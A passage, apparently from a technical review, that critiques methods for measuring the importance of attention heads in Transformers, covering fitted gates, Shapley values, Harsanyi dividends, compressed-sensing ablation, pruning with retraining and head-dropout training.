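Few heads helped with syntax in every run, but about 70% helped in at least one. In each model, the two "any run" figures for syntax add up to at least 119%, so at least 19% of the heads must have received both labels. Most of these heads probably received them in different runs, since G⁺ and G⁻ rarely contradict each other within a run.

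Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The redundant pair would produce the same kind of result on a small scale. But some of the variation may be noise in the fitting. If the alternative sets are real, each should do about equally well on new examples, and closing a head's gate should have opposite effects in two runs that label it differently.

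### A setting that works may not be the normal one

To check the scores, Nam and colleagues started from the G⁺ gates and worked down each ranking, comparing the log-probability of the right answer with the heads' gates at 0 and at 1. Closing the gates of facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, closing those of irrelevant heads barely changed it, and closing those of interfering heads kept raising it until none were left. The other gates stayed at their fitted values throughout, so the test confirms what the heads do in the gated model, which for some heads may differ from what they do in the intact model.

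This matters most for the facilitation score, because it comes from G⁻. On syntax, about three quarters of those gates are below 0.5, so the score measures whether a head is needed after most of the others are turned down or off. The fit avoids one weakness of the keep-one test by searching for a combination of heads that still works, but the intact model may not rely on that combination.

A comparison with activation patching is more reassuring, because patching leaves the other heads ungated. Nam and colleagues used patching to find heads in Llama 3.2 3B that matter for six word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and for continuing abstract patterns like ABA. These heads had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. For the comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, since a head that matters could look irrelevant in a single run.

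Han, Zeng and colleagues found in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that masking a selected set of heads makes language models carry out a task the prompt never asks for. The intact models have the ability but don't use it on those prompts. Fitting gates is a limited form of training, so it carries some of the same risk of finding hidden pathways as the interventions Liu and Chen trained.

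The same caution applies when gates are fitted to preserve one ability and destroy another. Nam and colleagues did this with a model's abilities to learn a task from an instruction and from ten worked examples. They fitted the gates on five of the six word tasks and tested them on the sixth. Gates meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy at forming plurals from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples and from 98% to 0% when it gave an instruction. Gates fitted to do the reverse lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also lowered accuracy with an instruction to 21%.

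Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that the two abilities use partly separate heads, and the transfer to an unseen task supports that interpretation. However, the fit rewards any gate setting that ruins performance on one kind of prompt, including one that does so by sending later layers unfamiliar input only on those prompts. A score of 0% therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the suppressed heads for that ability.

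### Shapley values

The Shapley value doesn't search for one good setting. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. For attention heads, imagine starting with every head removed and putting them back one at a time in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins:

φ_h = average over all orders of [ V(earlier heads and h) − V(earlier heads) ]

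V is the model's score with a given set of heads. In the redundant pair, whichever head is added first raises the score by 40 points, and the other adds nothing. Each head is first in half the orders, so each gets a value of 20, and the two values sum to the 40 points the pair adds.

The Shapley value can't tell redundancy from cooperation, however. The second column below describes two heads that achieve nothing unless both are present.

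| | Redundant heads | Complementary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with either one alone | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy with both | 90% | 90% |
| Leave-one-out, each head | 0 | 40 |
| Keep-one, each head | 40 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each head | 20 | 20 |

The two removal tests together distinguish the cases, while the average hides the difference.

Averaging does not remove the effect of offsets either. The table gives Shapley values for the four-head layer, based on accuracy (counting no answer as 50%) and on the average margin in the version with normalisation.

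| Head | Signal | Shapley value, accuracy | Shapley value, normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 25 points | 0.26 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 25 points | 0.16 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0 points | 0.13 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 points | 0 |

With accuracy, h3 gets no more credit than the empty head. The margin gives a much better ranking than the keep-one test, which put h3 first, although h2 still scores somewhat higher than h3. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses the network's whole output as V instead of a single score. In a network that generates faces, for example, each unit's Shapley value is then a set of images.

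The average also includes the unnatural states that make keep-one tests hard to interpret. When heads are added in random order, each head is equally likely to be added at any position. In a layer of 16 heads, one sixteenth of the average is therefore the keep-one score minus the empty layer's score, and another sixteenth is the leave-one-out test. Half of the average comes from sets that contain fewer than half of the other heads.

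Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, faced this problem with XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT with 144 heads. They wanted to find heads that help in one language and hurt performance in another. Exact Shapley values would require running the model with each of the 2^144 sets of heads, so they sampled random orders and removed heads from the complete model in each order. They stopped once fewer than half the heads remained, to favour a head's effect "when the majority of the full network is present".

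With that cut-off, the values are no longer guaranteed to add up to the model's total score, but the trade-off seems worthwhile. When Held and Yang later pruned the model, neither their ranking nor the gradient ranking of Michel and colleagues kept accuracy well above chance once more than 80% of the heads were removed. In a full Shapley average over 144 heads, about a fifth of the measurements come from sets that small, where accuracy is already so close to chance that removing another head can barely lower it.

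With 44% of the heads left, pruning by the truncated values gave an accuracy 15.1 points higher than pruning by ordinary sampled Shapley values. Held and Yang also stopped sampling a head early once it was clearly not harmful, which may account for some of the gain.

Removing the four to nine heads with negative values raised accuracy on sentence-pair classification by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages, whereas removing the same number at random usually lowered it. One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and a negative one for the other 14 languages. So a head's contribution can depend on the text as well as on the other heads.

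*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) used the same cut-off to study 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa. Related constructions tended to rely on similar heads, and removing just the top 10 of the 144 heads lowered accuracy considerably.

### Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend, another idea from game theory, measures what a set of heads adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. For two heads it is

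w(A, B) = V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither)

The redundant pair has a dividend of 90 − 90 − 90 + 50 = −40, and the complementary pair has 90 − 50 − 50 + 50 = +40. For larger sets, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all subsets, with the sign alternating by subset size. A head's Shapley value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every set it belongs to. For each redundant head, that gives 40 − 20 = 20.

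Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, calculated dividends in Llama and Qwen models. Because n players form 2^n sets, they treated heads that share keys and values as one player. This left eight players and 256 sets per layer. They masked a head by making it attend almost equally to every token, much as Kovaleva and colleagues had. For V they used ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer, because accuracy was a poor way to tell sets apart.

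In every layer, a few sets had large positive dividends, most had dividends close to zero, and some had negative ones. Qu and colleagues interpret the negative dividends as competition between heads. This doesn't follow, because the redundant pair has a dividend of −40 even though neither head harms the other. Competition would be a better description if adding a head lowered the score, but a negative dividend doesn't show that it does.

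They then tried to reduce the supposed competition. In each layer, they kept the set of heads with the largest dividend unchanged and weakened the other heads' attention to tokens that received an unusually large share of attention. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight text-classification tasks rose from 66.5% to 77.0%, and the Qwen models improved too. Adjusting every head did worse than leaving the model unchanged. So exempting some heads matters, but protecting random sets of the same size would better test whether the dividends pick the right ones.

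Qu and colleagues also report that the sum of all dividends in the first layer rose from −3.93 to 371.5. If 371.5 were the log-odds of a single answer, the error probability would be about 1 in 10^161, so the totals must be on some other scale, perhaps summed over examples, and they are hard to use as a measure of cooperation. The individual dividends are easier to interpret, but they come from masking one layer at a time, so the intact layers could compensate as they did in the original keep-one experiments.

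Dividends can be calculated without removing anything, so that every activation is natural. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) records which token each head attends to most and replaces the model's score with the entropy of these records, a measure of how much they vary. But the result describes how heads' attention varies and overlaps, and gives little evidence of whether the answer depends on it. For example, a head that attends to the previous token on every text has almost no entropy, even if an induction head depends on it.

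### Solving for a few important heads

Bair and colleagues, whose comparison of zero and mean ablation came up earlier, found their mathematics heads by compressed sensing. This technique recovers a long list of numbers from few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero. They zeroed a random set of heads, recorded the model's accuracy, and repeated this with other sets. They then assumed that the damage adds up:

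accuracy in run i = baseline − Σ_j Φ_ij · d_j + noise

Φ_ij is 1 if run i removed head j and 0 otherwise, and d_j is the damage from losing that head. With far fewer runs than heads, many values of d_j would fit the data. Bair and colleagues chose among them with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the estimates and sets many to zero. They also arranged the sets so that each head was removed about equally often.

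In tests of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, 100 runs each removed about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads. The table compares the damage from removing the five heads each search selected.

| Search method | Runs | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove heads singly, fix the worst, repeat | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| Remove each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Compressed sensing | 100 | 48.4 |

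The last figure is better than the average over several seeds, which was 40.6. The lists of heads were also unstable. With 100 runs, the method found on average only one of the two heads that single removals ranked highest. With 300 runs, it found about two thirds of them. Most of the damage came from two heads, and earlier work had independently found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

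The same approach found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal lowered the mathematics score by 60.5 points and scores on general language tests by 1.0. Programming ability in Llama 3.1 8B was less concentrated, and removing the heads found for it lowered the programming score by 11.7 points.

In several models the search also returned "universal heads", which Bair and colleagues set aside. These were usually in the first two layers. Zeroing one of them in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on general language tests. The model repeated sentences, and on one set of programming problems it kept writing the same function to test for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads support basic functions needed for coherent text. But zeroing the head could also cause this collapse by giving all the later layers unfamiliar input. Replacing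 the head's output with its average would help to distinguish these explanations.

Bair and colleagues usually removed only 1 to 5% of the heads at a time, because larger removals damaged the model too much to reveal what individual heads contributed. The models they measured were therefore much closer to the intact model than those used in a keep-one test or a full Shapley average. Removing so few heads also makes it more reasonable to treat interactions between heads as noise.

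*ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates those interactions instead. The method zeroes many sets of heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then fits a model that includes the joint effects of groups of heads. On history questions, it chose which heads to keep better than a Lasso that only added up separate effects. In deeper layers, interactions accounted for more of the fitted pattern, especially those between heads in the same layer.

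Bair and colleagues found that their simpler method did about as well as *ProxySPEX* at choosing which five heads to remove on mathematics. With 300 runs, it chose heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 for *ProxySPEX* with 500 runs. But the original *ProxySPEX* experiments used 5,000 runs, and an additive estimate can be good enough to choose five heads yet still fail to predict what happens when a researcher removes most of a layer.

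Staying close to the intact model makes it easy to miss redundant pairs such as A and B. If each run removes 2% of the heads at random, A and B are both missing in about one run in 2,500. A search with 100 runs would almost certainly never remove both, so it would miss the 40-point loss and rate both heads at zero, as the leave-one-out test does. Conditional co-ablation avoids this, but only if the researcher already knows the main heads.

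## Models trained or retrained with heads missing

None of the tests so far, including the fitted gates, changed the model's weights. If a lone head fails because it was never trained to work alone, a model trained with heads missing should be able to do its task without them.

### Sorting with one head or two

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to write out 16 different numbers in ascending order. One head in one layer is enough for this task. Some of their two-layer models, which had one head per layer, still sorted perfectly after the second layer's attention was removed.

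They then trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, each head wide enough to sort on its own, and zeroed one head before the output projection, which is the same as keeping only one. They reported the less harmful of the two removals for each model, yet all 20 models lost most of their accuracy. So although a head trained alone can learn to sort, the heads in these models couldn't sort without each other.

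This fits the explanation, but the two heads may also have performed different parts of the task. One-layer models with one head fail to sort lists much longer than those in training, while models with two heads succeed. The second head evidently changes the solution that the model learns, so removing it may disrupt a computation that needs both heads. The zeros could also have left an offset uncancelled, as in the counting model of Zsámboki and colleagues.

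The scoring is also strict, because a list counts as correct only if all 16 numbers are right. A damaged model that got each number right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 19%.

The result held for up to three heads per layer. With four or eight, dispensable heads became more common. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a related pattern in a simplified attention model. When the data had F hidden features, a model with H heads could lose about H − F of them without much harm, leaving roughly one head per feature. The sorting result may therefore be weak evidence about layers with 12 or 16 heads.

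A model's dependence on a head can also result from arbitrary details of training, such as the scale of the starting weights. Among the sorting models with two layers of one head each, 26 of 100 needed the second layer's attention when both layers started with weights of the same scale. All of them needed it when the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger.

### Lone heads that work without retraining

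Some heads work alone even though the model was never trained with heads missing. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks to label images. Each prompt contains two labelled images and then a third from the same class as one of them. The labels change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find the right one in the prompt, which is what induction heads do. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy.

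When Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest of the second layer's eight heads, the model was still about 98% accurate. It was about equally accurate when they removed only that head. Several other heads also did well alone. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, but when they kept a single head, the model scored higher the more strongly that head attended to the right label. They therefore found keeping one head more informative than removing one.

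The likely reason is that all eight heads do the same job and their outputs add up. The absence of later layers can't be the whole explanation, because the counting model also has none and its lone heads mostly failed. A head that wasn't trained to work alone can still do so if its output already points in the right direction without the other heads.

Singh and colleagues also retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, even when its second-layer head had contributed little in the full model, but all learned more slowly than the full model. The head that was strongest in the full model learned fastest alone, but the second strongest was the third slowest.

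### Removing heads while the rest adapt

The idea of letting a model adjust to its losses is as old as the keep-one test. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, started from a fully trained English-Russian translator with 144 heads, 48 of each attention type. They put a gate g_h on every head and continued training with the loss

translation loss + λ · Σ_h P(g_h ≠ 0)

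The second term penalises the expected number of open gates, so a larger λ removes more heads. For every batch of training examples, each gate takes a random value between 0 and 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 or 1. The weights therefore adapt while heads are switched on and off. By the end of training, nearly every gate has settled at open or closed.

One experiment gated only the encoder's heads and froze the decoder, so the decoder could not take over the functions of removed heads. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU on WMT, a standard translation dataset. Removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles.

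They then gated all three attention types and compared each pruned model with a model trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer. The table gives the WMT results.

| Heads left, of 144 | BLEU, pruned while training | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The translator lost 0.7 BLEU with 82% of its heads removed. Michel and colleagues' translator, which was not retrained, could lose only about 20% of its heads before the damage became noticeable. The models and languages differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the collapse without retraining happens because the model hasn't adjusted to the missing heads.

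The models trained from scratch did slightly worse than the pruned models. Voita and colleagues think that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them from the start. The pruned models also had the advantage of starting from a model that was already trained.

Models with a single head in every layer can also work. In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) compared a 24-layer model with 16 heads per layer to a 384-layer model with one head per layer. Both have 384 heads and are roughly the same size. The deeper model did consistently better once they had stabilised its training. At ordinary depth, several heads are usually better than one. Voita and colleagues cite an earlier result in which translation models with eight heads scored almost 1 BLEU higher than single-head models of the same size.

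Neither comparison reproduces a keep-one test. The deep model has extra layers in place of the missing heads, and a single-head translator of the same size has a much wider head than the one left after a researcher removes seven of eight.

As Voita and colleagues removed more heads and the model adapted, surviving heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The main limit of all such evidence is that retraining changes the weights, so success afterwards shows what a head can learn to do, not what it did in the original model.

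### Before and after retraining

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) show how little can be learned about a model's original parts from its score after retraining. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks, least important first, as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The remaining parts formed a "good" subnetwork. They then built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the discarded parts, adding others at random when there were too few.

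They then reset each subnetwork to BERT's original pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across the tasks and reached 0.80 on MNLI, while always giving the most common answer averaged 0.42. Random subnetworks mostly did about as well as the good ones. Anyone who saw only the retrained scores might conclude that the discarded parts had mattered almost as much as the parts that were kept.

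To separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, Prasanna and colleagues also trained a similar subnetwork from random weights, and it averaged 0.52. The bad subnetworks' extra 0.15 must therefore come from something useful in the pretrained weights, though the fine-tuned model did not necessarily use it. Most of these subnetworks contained over half the model, far more than a single head.

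Retraining doesn't always erase the differences between methods of choosing what to remove. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports experiments that removed whole layers and then briefly retrained the model. Random selection was competitive with careful methods when a quarter of the layers were removed, but when half were removed it kept only 20.5% of normalised performance, compared with 42.2% for the best method.

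Pruning can change how the remaining parts rank in importance, even before any retraining. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned heads and feed-forward channels from Llama models and recalculated the importance of what remained. The rank correlation with the original importance was 0.95 to 0.98 after they removed 10%, but 0.69 to 0.77 after they removed 50%. The most and least important parts tended to keep their ranks, while those in the middle moved most.

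Retraining may also repair something other than the ability under study. Salim and colleagues found that general instruction data helped the pruned models more than school mathematics problems did, even on a mathematics test. They suggest that much of the loss came from models failing to respond coherently to the prompt. If a model with only one head left recovers quickly, it may have relearned how to give an answer while the head's contribution stayed the same.

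### Dropping heads at random during training

A model can also practise with missing heads from the start. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, trained translators while switching off whole heads at random. With H heads in a layer and n of them left on, the layer's output during training is

attention output = (H/n) · Σ_h ξ_h · Att_h(x)

If 3 of 16 heads are off during training, the remaining heads' outputs are scaled by a factor of 16/13, or about 1.23. With this scaling, the layer's average output over all possible choices of 3 heads to turn off equals the intact layer's output. After training, all heads are on and the factor is 1.

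On English-German translation, switching off heads at a constant rate of 20% during training raised BLEU from 28.7 to 29.2. Dropping more heads at the beginning and end of training raised it to 29.4. The heads also became less dependent on one another. Removing the most important head from an encoder-decoder layer lowered BLEU by an average of 1.05 in the ordinary translator and 0.70 in the one trained with scheduled dropping. For the encoder's own attention, the drop shrank from 0.47 to 0.28. The translator trained with scheduled dropping also tolerated more pruning.

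These results support the explanation, but a keep-one test would still be out of distribution for this translator. When each head has a 20% chance of being dropped, the chance that exactly one of 16 heads stays on in a given layer is about 1 in 2.4 billion, so the model had effectively no training with lone heads.

Rescaling wouldn't solve the problem either. In the earlier example, 16 uncorrelated outputs of length 1 add up to a length of about 4, but a single output multiplied by 16 has length 16. With 13 heads on, the rescaled sum is only about 11% too long. Rescaling also doesn't remove an offset. In the invented four-head layer, multiplying h1 by 4 gives 16 or 8, so the model still answers +1 every time.

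Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads*, trained translators in exactly the conditions of a leave-one-out test. They start from an identity:

Σ_h Att_h = (1/H) · Σ_i [ H/(H − 1) · Σ_{h≠i} Att_h ]

An ordinary layer with H attention heads is the average of H smaller layers, each with one head missing and the rest scaled up. Peng and colleagues trained translation models with eight heads per layer, updating one randomly chosen seven-head version at a time. This barely changed BLEU on a large dataset, from 27.6 to 27.7, and raised it from 34.6 to 34.9 on a smaller one. Letting the input determine the weight of each version raised the scores to 28.4 and 35.5.

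Removing one head from the model with random choices and multiplying the others by 8/7 recreates a normal training condition in that layer, so unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain any damage. Training a model in the same way for keep-one tests may hurt its performance, since Peng and colleagues report "underwhelming performance" in preliminary runs with fewer heads in each version.

### Using only some heads for each token

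Some newer designs normally use only some of their heads at a time, even after training. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a layer that selects a few heads for each token. *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into mixture-of-head attention, which keeps the total number of heads the same as in an ordinary model. Some heads are always on. A small component called a router scores the others for each token, switches on the highest-scoring ones and weights their outputs.

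| Model trained from scratch | All heads, ordinary attention | 75% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 84.8% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Small language model | 43.9% | 44.6% | 45.4% |
| Larger language model | 47.9% | 48.5% | 47.5% |

The figures are accuracies, averaged over six tests for the language models. Image generators were less tolerant of missing heads. With 90% of their heads on, they did slightly better than ordinary image generators, but with 75% they did worse.

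A model can work with half its heads off if it is trained that way. But Jin and colleagues use a router that picks heads to suit each token, so different tokens can use different heads. A keep-one test forces every token to use the same head, and Jin and colleagues never kept fewer than half the heads on.

They also converted LLaMA3-8B to use 75% of its heads, keeping the first 16 of the 32 heads in each layer on permanently. They switched the other heads on or off without weighting any outputs, because weighting changed the distribution of the layer's output so much that repairing it would have taken a great deal of training. The converted model regained over 95% of its original performance within 10 billion tokens of training. This recovery again shows how readily a model can reorganise itself, since the permanent heads were chosen only by their position in the layer.

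The final model averaged 64.0% on 14 tests, 2.4 points above the original. But it had also trained on 400 billion additional tokens, 300 billion of them before the conversion, so the higher score isn't evidence that fewer heads are better. Its score on one Chinese test rose from 50.7% to 64.4%, which probably reflects the new data. A fair comparison would give the same training to a LLaMA3-8B that keeps all its heads.

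### What a decisive comparison would need

The invented four-head layer shows which kind of retraining could help. Suppose we keep one head and retrain either the model's threshold alone or both the threshold and the head. The last column assumes that the head's input contains the right answer.

| Head kept | No retraining | Threshold retrained | Head retrained too |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 or h3 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
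| h4 | no answer | 50% | 100% |

Retraining only the threshold distinguishes the heads that carry a signal from h4, which carries none. This distinction disappears if the head itself is retrained, because h4 can then learn to do something it never did before.

In a real model, the equivalent is to keep one head in a layer, freeze that head and everything before it, and retrain only what comes after. The later layers might learn the task without the head, so the experiment needs two controls with the same retraining, one with no heads in the layer and one with a randomly initialised head in place of the original. The intact model also needs the same extra training. If the model with the original head clearly beats both controls, the head's output carried useful information that the later layers couldn't use before retraining. This doesn't prove that the intact model used the information, which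 requires a test on the intact model, such as scaling the head down slightly.

To show whether one head can learn the task at all, a separate run should train the model from its original starting weights with only that head in the layer, at the same width and on the same data. Singh and colleagues come closest to the full comparison. They tested lone heads both after joint training and after training alone, but they didn't retrain the later parts of the model around a frozen head.

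The two-head sorting models would suit this test because they are small and a single head is known to be enough. A researcher could freeze the surviving head and retrain only the feed-forward block and the output step. If sorting recovered with the original head but not with a random one, the failure would lie mainly in how the rest of the model used the head's output. If it didn't recover, the head had probably depended on the other head for part of the computation.
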